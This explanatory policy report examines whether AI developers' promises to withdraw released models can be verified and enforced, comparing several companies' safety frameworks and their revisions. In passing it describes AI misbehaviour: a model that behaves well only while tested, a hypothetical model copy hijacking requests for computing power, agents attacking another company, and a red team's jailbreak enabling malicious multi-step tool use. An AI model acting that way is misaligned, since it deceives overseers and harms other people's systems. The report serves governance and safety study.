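# Promises to withdraw a released AI model after an incident: can they be verified and enforced?

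## What it means to withdraw a released AI model

Withdrawing an AI model means ending all outside access, temporarily or permanently, to a version that the public or paying customers could already use. The companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they judge and limit severe risks. Some of these frameworks include a promise to restrict or withdraw a released model that proves too dangerous. The value of such a promise depends on whether outsiders can tell whether the company has kept it, and on whether anyone can make the company act if it hasn't. Both questions are hard to discuss without knowing what the company would have to switch off, on whose machines, and with whose cooperation.

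### How a model reaches its users

A language model consists of weights and software. The weights are a file of billions of numbers that the developer produces through training, and the software uses them to turn a request into a reply. With a hosted model, the weights sit on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Users send requests through an app, or from their own programs through a programming interface (API), and receive replies but never a copy of the model. The operator can put filters, account checks and usage caps between users and the weights, and can also stop answering requests altogether.

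An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own hardware, without sending requests through the developer's servers.

Many businesses buy hosted models through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft, which makes it less clear which company holds the model. Some of these resellers act mainly as a storefront. According to a May 2026 answer on Microsoft's support forum, Microsoft handled the billing for Claude, Anthropic's model family, and the address to which programs send requests, while Anthropic's own services ran the model. InfoQ (2026) has since reported an option that hosts Claude on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with Anthropic still responsible for processing the data.

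Other resellers run the model themselves. AWS explains in *Data protection*, a documentation page for its Bedrock model service, that it keeps a deployment account for each developer in each region, copies the developer's model software into that account, and gives the developer no access to it. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in Azure in a similar way, and states that the models do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates.

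Anthropic can switch Claude off on its own servers at any time, but it needs AWS to act to switch it off in Bedrock.

### Why a danger can surface after release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives two broad reasons why the tests developers run before release don't settle whether a model is safe.

Tests miss some problems because the tools for assessing risk are still new and the range of possible uses is too wide to cover. Some failures appear only when a model interacts with other systems or faces attackers who have plenty of time, and some harms take months to build up. O'Brien and colleagues also raise the possibility that a deceptive model could detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends.

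How much a test finds also depends on how long the testers have. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Xander Davies, who leads the red team (the staff who attack models to find their flaws) at the UK's AI Security Institute, about testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Within a few hours of getting access, his team had a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, that worked for single questions. After two more days, they had extended it so that it sometimes allowed several steps of malicious action with software tools. A public release gives far more people much longer to find such flaws than this one expert team had.

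The other reason is that a released model can become more capable without any change to its weights. People find better ways to prompt it, connect it to tools, or build agents, which are programs that call the model repeatedly to carry out a long task. Developers also ship small updates that may not go through a full assessment.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical company that raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour now run properly, startups package them for the mass market, and journalists soon discover that opposition forces are using them to destabilise a small country's government. In another of their cases, a hosted model's filters work well for months, until someone leaks a competing model's weights and attackers use that model to devise prompts that beat the filters. These are thought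 experiments from 2023, but it seems right that a test before release measures a model under conditions that will change.

### The range of responses

Withdrawal is among the more severe things a developer can do when it finds such a problem. O'Brien and colleagues sort the options into five categories: restrictions on users, caps on how often people can use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown. They treat switching people to an older or weaker model as a fallback that accompanies the other measures. Here are the options in order of severity.

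| Response | What the user sees | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Block certain outputs | Refusals on some subjects, otherwise no change | The full model, behind a filter |
| Limit users or functions | A closed or slowed account, or a missing feature such as web browsing | The full model, for everyone who still qualifies |
| Send requests to a weaker model | An answer, possibly a worse one, with or without a notice | Both models |
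| Roll back | The same product name with an older version behind it | The older version, and the newer one too if customers can still call it by its version number |
| Withdraw | An error message, or a gap in the menu | Nothing for outsiders; the company keeps the weights and its staff may still use them |
| Delete the weights | The same as after a withdrawal | Nothing, provided that no copy survives |

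The mild options leave the dangerous ability in place. An output filter can stop text that looks like malware or a viral genome, but only if the filter recognises it. Developers can also retrain a model to avoid a subject, but a good enough jailbreak can get around this. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of answers), steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the capability behind them.

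A company can limit who uses a model with either a blocklist, which shuts out particular people, or an allowlist, which shuts out everyone not on it. An allowlist can come very close to withdrawal. If the company in the first invented case had kept the model available to a few emergency services and moved everybody else to last year's version, most customers would not have been able to tell the difference from a withdrawal. The change would still count as a restriction, because some outsiders would have kept their access.

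A rollback or a switch to a weaker model helps only if the substitute lacks the same flaw, and nobody may know whether it does in the first hours of an incident. O'Brien and colleagues therefore count removing earlier versions as part of pulling a model from the market. The other three measures in their shutdown category are cutting power to the servers, decommissioning the model (which can include destroying it), and a moratorium on restoring it until an independent review approves. The moratorium seems the most important for anyone relying on a withdrawal, because without one the company can restore the model the next day.

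In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models, the wish to offer them again, and a more speculative concern for the models' welfare. Anthropic can therefore withdraw a Claude model, but deleting its weights would break the promise. As long as the promise stands, the company would have to store and guard even the weights of a model too dangerous to sell.

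### Retirement, non-release and internal use

Developers often withdraw models for reasons unrelated to danger. Anthropic explains in its preservation commitments that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number it serves, so it retires older ones. This commercial retirement follows a timetable. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice and a recommended replacement before a publicly released model retires. Anthropic gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026 and retired it on November 30, 61 days later. After that date, requests to the model fail with a "not found" error.

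OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a longer minimum notice period of six months for generally available models, with an exception where "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". A safety withdrawal would have to rely on that exception, because even 60 days is too long to wait in an emergency.

Retirement and withdrawal look the same to customers afterward, but they differ in the reason and in the amount of warning. A company could therefore retire a troublesome old model on schedule and never mention its problems.

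A decision not to release a model is easier to distinguish from a withdrawal. No outsider has used the model, no customer's product depends on it, and no reseller has a version on sale. The company gives up potential revenue, possibly a lot, but doesn't disrupt any product already in use.

A developer might close a model to the public while its own staff keep using it to write code. This report counts that as a withdrawal, because outside access has ended. How much this improves safety depends on the kind of danger. If outsiders were using the model to write malware, ending public access stops that use. If the model itself did something dangerous, staff who connect it to the company's internal systems are still exposed to the same behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this sort in which the developer also cancels its planned further training of the model. A promise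 to withdraw a model from the public doesn't cover internal use or further training unless the text says so.

Public and internal access are not always separate in practice. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, quotes Anthropic's account of a June 2026 US order. The order led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers, and it also covered the company's own foreign-national employees.

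### When a partner still sells the model

The definition is harder to apply when a developer has removed a model from its own app or API but a cloud company still sells it, which happens routinely. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the platforms that Anthropic operates, and partners that run the models themselves set their own dates. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an end date of April 8, 2027 on Bedrock, 129 days after Anthropic removed it from its own API. The gap for Claude Opus 4.1 is 156 days.

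The end of Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, was even more drawn out:

- April 20, 2026 on Anthropic's own API
- August 23 on Google's cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations*
- September 10 in Bedrock's US regions
- November 27 in one of Bedrock's Canadian regions

OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the same pattern. It left the ChatGPT app on February 13, 2026, but was scheduled to retire from standard Azure deployments on March 31, according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2026).

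All of these were ordinary retirements, and the delays gave customers time to move. Nobody claimed that the models were dangerous. But these cases show that when a developer says it has removed a model, that may be true only of its own service for months. While a partner still sells the model, it is at most restricted, not withdrawn.

In an emergency, the developer needs the partner to move quickly. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers' agreements require any company holding the weights to comply when the developer decides to restrict or withdraw a model. Only fragments of such terms are public. AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched on Bedrock since September 7, 2026, sets a notice period of six months or 45 days. It explicitly exempts one model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's own terms, including their exceptions for safety or compliance. The general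 policy mentions no such exception for other developers' models, though a private contract could well contain one.

Both companies' definitions also leave room for some customers to keep using a model after it is withdrawn. On Bedrock, requests to a model fail after its end date unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer for continued access. OpenAI describes a "shutdown" model as one that no longer accepts requests through the *standard* API. There may be harmless reasons for this, such as a large customer needing a few more months. A full withdrawal would have to end any such arrangements too.

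### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can no longer meet the definition of withdrawal. The downloaded copies run without contacting the developer, so it cannot stop their use by refusing requests or closing accounts. People who have the model can also copy it to others, and the developer has no list of who has it.

O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework for this reason. They give the open models BLOOM and Llama 2 as examples, and call the restrictions they discuss "largely unenforceable" for such models. Everything else they propose depends on developers controlling access. They accept that there are good reasons to give outsiders more than superficial access, and suggest that developers look for ways to provide some of the benefits of openness without publishing the weights. They also think policymakers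 should explore whether the law could require developers to keep control of high-risk models.

If an intruder copies the weights of a hosted model, the intruder's copy will still run after the developer shuts down its own service, just as a published copy would. A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model only if it has kept the weights secure until then.

A developer can still take down a published model's official download page. Newcomers then have to find the file somewhere else, which will put off casual users. Taking the page down does more good within hours of release than after a month. It doesn't remove existing copies, and anyone who has one can upload it again.

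The developer can also try to end the licence, if its terms allow that. Enforcing a licence works only against people whom the developer can identify and who have something to lose, so it will not deter someone who wants the model for a cyberattack. It is more likely to work against a large company. Microsoft's terms for certain Llama models give Meta the right to enforce its conditions directly against Microsoft's customers, including a condition for products with more than 700 million monthly users. A company of that size will probably comply if Meta's lawyers write to it.

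Cloud companies can also stop some uses of a released model. O'Brien and colleagues note in an appendix that most large-scale use of AI models runs on clusters that cloud providers own. A provider could work out who is running an open or stolen model and shut it down, much as hosting companies shut down the servers behind illegal websites. AWS already stops hosting open models for commercial reasons. It removed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from Bedrock on July 7, 2026, though anyone with the weights can still run them elsewhere.

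This leverage depends on the size of the model. The "405B" model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at the common precision of two bytes each. That is more than ten data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold. Few people own that much hardware, so a coordinated refusal by cloud providers would stop most people from running the model. A model with one billion parameters needs about two gigabytes and can run on a laptop. Compression also reduces the leverage, because at half a byte per parameter the larger model shrinks to roughly 200 gigabytes, which a small company or a determined group could run on its own hardware. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that tracing an incident to the right cloud provider would require tools that still needed work when they wrote.

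### What a fast withdrawal needs in advance

Even for a hosted model, which the developer can shut off directly, quick withdrawal takes preparation. O'Brien and colleagues base their framework on cybersecurity incident response, with four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. The speed of a withdrawal depends mostly on the preparation stage.

A company needs triggers, which are conditions that oblige it to act. One of the paper's examples is clear evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The plan is for the company to hold an emergency meeting and decide to keep the model available only to safety-critical users, while everyone else uses the previous generation until the company has fixed the problem.

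A promise to withdraw a model also has to settle who may shut it down. O'Brien and colleagues don't prescribe an answer, but they discuss automatic responses for cases where people would be too slow, and shared authority modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. In their third invented case, a model starts giving irrelevant answers to about 15% of requests at one in the morning, because one running copy is hijacking requests meant for other copies to gain computing power. Over the next hour the share rises to about 30%. When 3% of responses draw a complaint, an automatic limit shuts out all but a few essential users. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that this is some kind of hack. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, and the team's leader shuts the model down on the authority of a written playbook.

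A shutdown trigger that looks precise can depend heavily on what people happen to report, as the 3% limit in this story shows. Only about one bad answer in ten reaches a person who can rate it, because the rest go to other software. If the limit counts complaints as a share of all requests, a 15% fault can produce complaints on at most 1.5% of them, and the fault has to reach 30% before complaints can reach 3%. If half of the people who see a bad answer don't rate it, even a 30% fault produces complaints on only 1.5% of requests, and the automatic shutdown doesn't happen. The paper doesn't discuss this problem, though it does give the team a second source of warning, reports from large clients.

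Much of the remaining preparation is contractual. The developer should state in its terms that it may restrict or remove a model, and should require safety-critical customers to maintain a backup. Uptime guarantees need an exception for emergencies, because otherwise they put pressure on the developer to restore a dangerous model. The developer should also keep records of who hosts the model and who has full access to it, and know which customers to call first.

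O'Brien and colleagues want a very high bar for returning a model to service after a serious failure, with extensive tests that ideally involve people from outside the company.

### What a shutdown does to the people who depend on a model

O'Brien and colleagues cite the emergency shutdowns in nuclear plants, stock exchanges and elevators as precedents for shutting down an AI model. Stopping an elevator leaves its passengers stuck for a while, but shutting down a general-purpose model can disable thousands of unrelated products, and its developer may not know what some of them do. O'Brien and colleagues expect a full shutdown to do more damage than a targeted restriction, and they think it could lead to deaths or serious economic loss in certain industries.

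The main remedy O'Brien and colleagues propose is a fallback, which a safety-critical customer should arrange with the developer beforehand. It might be continued access through an allowlist, an earlier version of the model, ordinary software without AI, or human operators. None of these is certain to work. For example, an older model may accept only shorter inputs, which would break a product that relies on long documents. A contract can make the customer responsible for keeping a backup, but if the customer neglects it, the contract only determines who pays. For some tasks, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues think it may be wiser to limit the role of AI from the start than to plan for its removal.

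The fallback to human operators also assumes that the operators can still do the job. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that organisations lose skills while a system does the work for them and do not regain those skills as soon as it is withdrawn. The mechanism is plausible and older research on automation supports it, but the paper's own cases add little direct evidence. One is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, and Frimpong concedes that there is no independently verified account of how the company's recruiting changed afterwards. The other is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud while using a risk-scoring algorithm. The detailed record of that case shows that harm can outlast the system that caused it, but the harm came from using the system rather than from removing it.

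People can also become attached to a particular model. VentureBeat described a passionate movement of users fighting to preserve GPT-4o, and quoted a critic who saw the campaign as a symptom of how good the model had become at pleasing people. If the critic is right, a model that is dangerous because it pleases people so well will be among the harder ones to withdraw.

Much of the damage to customers also hurts the developer. It loses revenue while the model is down, and some customers will leave permanently for a competitor. If its contracts are badly drafted, it may face legal claims. Competitors with a similar flaw in their own models might do nothing and gain the customers it loses. O'Brien and colleagues worry that all this will lead companies to set the threshold for withdrawal too high, and that the problem will get worse as customers build more on each model. Microsoft withdrew its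 chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone had come to depend on either. To change the incentives, O'Brien and colleagues suggest measures that include regulatory oversight, financial rewards for companies that invest in preparation, and an insurance pool, like shipowners' mutual clubs, that would cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model.

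## What company safety frameworks promise, and how the promises have changed

A company that prepares for a withdrawal as O'Brien and colleagues recommend must decide in advance what will trigger one and who can order it. If it publishes those decisions in its safety framework, outsiders can hold it to them, though less firmly the more the text leaves open and the more easily the company can rewrite it.

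### The five parts of a promise

A complete promise to withdraw a model has five parts:

- a trigger, the condition that obliges the company to act
- an action, such as ending all outside access
- a deadline for the action
- a decision-maker, who rules on whether the trigger has occurred
- exceptions, the circumstances in which the company need not act

This invented promise has all of them. If someone shows the company that a jailbreak makes the model give working instructions for a nerve agent, and the company can't block the jailbreak within 24 hours, the head of security will end all outside access within another 12 hours. The promise doesn't apply if the same instructions are already easy to find online. Anyone who knows when the company received the report can check 36 hours later whether the model is still available.

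Without a deadline, the company could leave the model running for months and maintain that it was still working on a fix. If no decision-maker is named, staff who want to act may wait for approval from somebody who doesn't know the decision is theirs. A broad exception can make the rest of the promise ineffective, because the company itself will usually judge whether the exception applies.

Most promises in safety frameworks concern whether to release a model, rather than whether to withdraw it later. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists "conditions for halting deployment plans" among the elements that the frameworks share. These are commitments to stop deploying models if a dangerous capability appears before the company has suitable protections. A company can keep a promise not to release a model by waiting, but to keep a promise to withdraw one, it has to cut off paying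 customers. A promise to "pause deployment" is ambiguous because it could mean delaying a launch or switching off a model already in use.

The frameworks largely go back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish thresholds for severe risk, to explain what they would do if a model reached one, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This last promise, which covers release, specifies a fairly clear action, but each company sets its own thresholds, and METR noted in 2025 that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how the frameworks have changed, Zhu (2026) counts twelve developers that have published a framework since the summit.

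### What seven companies have promised

The table applies the five-part test to the Seoul commitments and to the frameworks of seven companies that signed them. Anthropic has three rows. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained two separate promises about released models, and *Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, contains neither. OpenAI's row describes its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025). The other frameworks, named as in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, are Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Their rows describe 2025 versions, and all of these five companies except Amazon have since issued a newer one.

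| Text | Trigger | Action | Deadline | Who decides | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Risks that the company can't keep below its thresholds | Don't develop or deploy | None | The company | None stated |
| Anthropic 2.2, missing safeguards | A model needs stricter safeguards, and neither these nor interim measures are adequate | Withdraw the model and substitute a weaker one | None for the withdrawal | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic may lower the required safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without equivalent ones |
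| Anthropic 2.2, emergencies | A severe jailbreak or vulnerability that nothing else can fix | Have procedures for restricting access | None | Not named | None stated |
| Anthropic 3.4 | A "highly capable" model, plus either a clear lead or competitors with strong safety measures | Delay development and deployment | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The duty that comes with a lead ends when the lead does |
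| OpenAI 2 | A model reaches the High or Critical capability level | Put sufficient safeguards in place | Before release | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI may adjust safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without them |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | A model reaches a critical capability level | Make a satisfactory case that it is safe | Before release | An "appropriate governance function" | Google may take competitors' risks into account |
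| Meta, 2025 | Meta rates a model high-risk or critical | Don't release | Before release | Meta | None in the clause |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A risk that Microsoft can't sufficiently mitigate | Pause development and deployment | None | Microsoft | None in the clause |
| Amazon, 2025 | A model exceeds a risk threshold without suitable safeguards | Don't deploy | Before release | Amazon | None in the clause |
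| xAI, 2025 | Running a system would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe | Shut it down fully for a time | None | xAI | None in the clause |

None of the rows gives a number of hours or days, and in every row the company itself judges whether its trigger has occurred. Only three rows clearly concern a model already in use, and two of those come from a policy that Anthropic has replaced. Microsoft's row could be read either way.

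xAI's 2025 promise comes closest to a withdrawal after an incident. It applied when xAI learned of an imminent threat, and a full temporary shutdown was among the steps the company said it would take. But xAI revised its framework in December 2025 and again in June 2026, and published no account of either revision. Zhu traced 48 commitments from the December text into the June one and found that xAI had weakened, removed or relocated 24 of them. Nobody should assume from the 2025 text that any particular promise still stands.

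OpenAI's position is also changing. A 2025 blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised version 2 for its clearer structure but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. In May 2026 the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on responding to critical safety incidents. OpenAI (2026) said this second document explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, and that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation.

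In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. There was also early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattack capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. The latest version of the framework in Zhu's collection, which runs into September, is still the one from April 2025.

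The August post does contain a promise with nearly all five parts, though it concerns OpenAI's own research. An automated monitor watches what models do with software tools and alerts the safety, security and research teams if it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the monitor's finding, and expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The pause should therefore come within about an hour of the finding. Pausing one training run costs far less than closing a product, which is probably part of why a company can accept such a short deadline. Still, the example shows that an AI company can write down a deadline and name the people who must meet it.

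### Anthropic's withdrawal clause of 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework took effect on May 14, 2025. It used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. ASL-2 was the baseline. ASL-3 applied, for example, to a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

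Section 6.2 of the policy set out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that it didn't have. Getting from there to a withdrawal took four steps:

1. Anthropic concludes that the model needs ASL-3 safeguards, either because tests show a dangerous capability or because they can't rule one out.
2. It finds that it can't put those safeguards in place immediately.
3. It looks for interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers, sending certain subjects to a weaker model, or making the monitoring more sensitive.
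4. If no interim measure is adequate, Anthropic "will de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the threshold until it can meet the standard.

The fourth step is firmly worded, but it depends on three judgments that the company makes about itself. Anthropic also described the situation as unlikely, and said it would choose whichever adequate safeguards changed the customer's experience least. That is a sensible way to treat customers, but it made withdrawal the last resort.

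A finding about what the model could do triggered the clause, so an incident could trigger it only indirectly. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly. A run of successful attacks might show that it no longer could, which would return the model to the second step. The policy required regular reviews of the safeguards' performance and a new approval at least once a year, but it specified no incident that would force an immediate decision.

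The testing schedule could also leave a long gap. Anthropic planned a full assessment of a model once six months' worth of new techniques for getting more out of it had accumulated, and aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month. If a new prompting method made a released model dangerous a week after one of these assessments, the routine schedule might not produce a decision for nearly seven months. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, could order an earlier assessment but didn't have to.

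Anthropic's promise about emergencies, in section 7.1, was to develop internal procedures for several kinds of incident, including severe jailbreaks of released models, and to test those procedures in exercises. They would cover "restricting access in safety emergencies that cannot otherwise be mitigated". The trigger here was an incident, but Anthropic had promised only to have a plan and rehearse it. It could keep that promise without ever restricting a model, and outsiders couldn't see the plan.

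To guard against theft, Anthropic also promised in version 2.2 to delete a model's weights if it could not protect them to the ASL-3 standard, even with interim measures. For a few months this promise overlapped with a later one to preserve the weights of every released model, and neither specified which took priority. The conflict was hypothetical, since Anthropic never reported a case that met the condition for deletion.

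Finally, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

### What Anthropic removed, kept and moved

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. It removed the provisions for withdrawing a model that lacked the required safeguards and for deleting poorly protected weights, along with the procedures and exercises for restricting access in an emergency. It also dropped a broader commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Anthropic had promised since the first version in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't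 put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

Anthropic still promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decisions, staff can still report violations anonymously, and an outside party still reviews each year whether the company followed its procedures.

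The consequence of a failed protection changed between versions 2.2 and 3.0. Under version 2.2, a shortfall led towards interim measures and ultimately to withdrawal. Under version 3.0, Anthropic will either keep its practices in line with its published descriptions or report noteworthy departures from them. The new reporting requirement is fairly demanding. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of all its public models and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Readers may learn more about a dangerous model from these reports than they would have under the old policy, but the new policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to withdraw a model when a report describes a serious failure.

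Some material moved to a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published shortly before California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026. Zhu found that commitments on security audits had moved there, and that Anthropic never connects the two documents in its account of the revision. The compliance framework also covers how the company responds to safety incidents, so it may contain a successor to the emergency procedures, though Anthropic does not make that connection in version 3.0 or the accompanying announcement. The compliance framework's own history is also hard to check. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu reports that the texts of the first three are no longer on the site that hosts it.

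Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February:

- Version 3.1 (April 2) redefined the threshold for AI that automates AI research, and clarified that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it.
- Version 3.2 (April 29) let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic's governance, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.
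- Version 3.3 (May 26) revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon.
- Version 3.4 (July 8) changed the AI research threshold again, and reduced the number of staff who must see the risk reports in full from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

None of these restored a duty to withdraw a model. The closest is Anthropic's statement, added in version 3.1 and still in 3.4, that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. "Deployment" could include a model already in use. But a company can strongly consider a pause and decide against it, and outsiders could not show that it hadn't considered the pause seriously enough. Anthropic (2026) described the addition as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance, because it had always been free to pause. That seems right, since every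 AI company is free to pause.

The commitments that remain firm depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment. The delay will last until Anthropic can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it has matched them.

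The second commitment no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. Suppose there are four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being able to make the argument. The chance that all four can is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. These figures are made up, but the condition gets harder to satisfy with every company that reaches the frontier. In a close race against a careless rival, neither scenario applies.

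### The argument about acting alone

Anthropic justifies the change by citing a collective action problem, in which each party's sacrifice achieves little unless the others make it too. It argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the rest carried on with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

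Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory study was also inconclusive, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the protections that the old policy foresaw for future models might also be impossible for a single company to provide. Anthropic's example was a level of security against the most capable state attackers that the research organisation RAND calls "currently not possible".

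The company says it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but preferred to admit the problem. This argument has some merit, because a company does less damage by openly withdrawing a promise before it falls due than by keeping the wording and redefining the terms.

Critics answer that a promise does not bind a company that can drop it. Zhu argues that nobody can hold a company to a standard it can revise unnoticed, and cites Brent Mittelstadt's earlier point that ethical principles for AI bind nobody until they are turned into enforceable practice. The objection also applies to changes that a company announces. The purpose of promising in advance is to settle what the company will do when keeping its word would hurt its business. Pressure from competitors is the most predictable reason it would, so a promise the company can drop under that pressure fails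 in the situation people wanted it for.

The footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic admitted the risk and pressed for regulation. That policy bound the company unless it invoked the exception, but since February 2026 it has been bound only if one of the two scenarios applies, which shifts the burden of proof. The new policy keeps some of the old conditions. If Anthropic relies heavily on its competitors' risks to justify going ahead, it must explain the comparison and its efforts to promote regulation, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

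The argument about acting alone was mainly about pausing development, and it's weaker for withdrawing a released model. A company that takes a model off the market loses sales, but its researchers can keep working with the model and learning from it. The argument also works better for some dangers than for others. If four competitors sell models that are just as helpful for making a biological weapon, an attacker who loses access to the withdrawn model will probably use one of theirs. But withdrawal does remove a danger if the model is much more capable than its competitors or has a flaw they don't share, such as a tendency to break into other companies' systems. Version 2.2 could have kept its withdrawal clause for these cases even if Anthropic was right about pausing development.

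A promise that a company can revoke can still change what the company builds while the promise is in force. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build the classifiers that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 partly to comply with that policy. This is the company's own account, but the safeguards exist.

Under both versions 2.2 and 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No customer, regulator or other outsider has to agree. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a new text before it took effect, but version 3.0 allows publication on the same day, so outsiders may get no warning.

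### How often companies announce what they change

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and listed the changes made by two companies that revised theirs during the study. According to Zhu, they observed that without a changelog, outsiders can't tell whether a company has adapted its framework or weakened it.

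Small edits weakened some of the commitments that Zhu quotes. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI research accelerating substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 compares the pace with "historical rates" instead, without a number or dates. The company had also said that it *would* update its safety arguments after adversarial testing, and now says that it *may* do so if it thinks this necessary. OpenAI replaced a promise to continue enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions this change.

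To measure how often this happens, Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with the companies' published explanations of their revisions, and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions. This gave 710 commitments, counting any statement that commits a company to a practice, with wording from "must" down to "may". He counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result.

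For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn of it. A company might, for example, promise to withdraw a dangerous model within 48 hours and later raise the limit to a week. The change is announced if the company writes in its changelog that withdrawals may now take longer. It is partially announced if the company writes only that it has revised its rules on released models, because a reader then knows where to look but not what changed. It is silent if the company leaves the subject out of the changelog.

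Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account of the changes, and these eight contain 392 material changes. Companies fully announced 140 of them and did not announce 118. They partially announced the other 134, about a third, by mentioning a topic without explaining what they had done. The strict measure counts both the partially announced and the unannounced changes, 252 in total, or 64%. The lenient measure counts only the unannounced changes, or 30%.

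The table shows the newest version of each company's framework that Zhu's collection includes, and the company's latest revision among the 12 pairs.

| Company | Newest version | Revision traced | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI | 2 (April 2025) | Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
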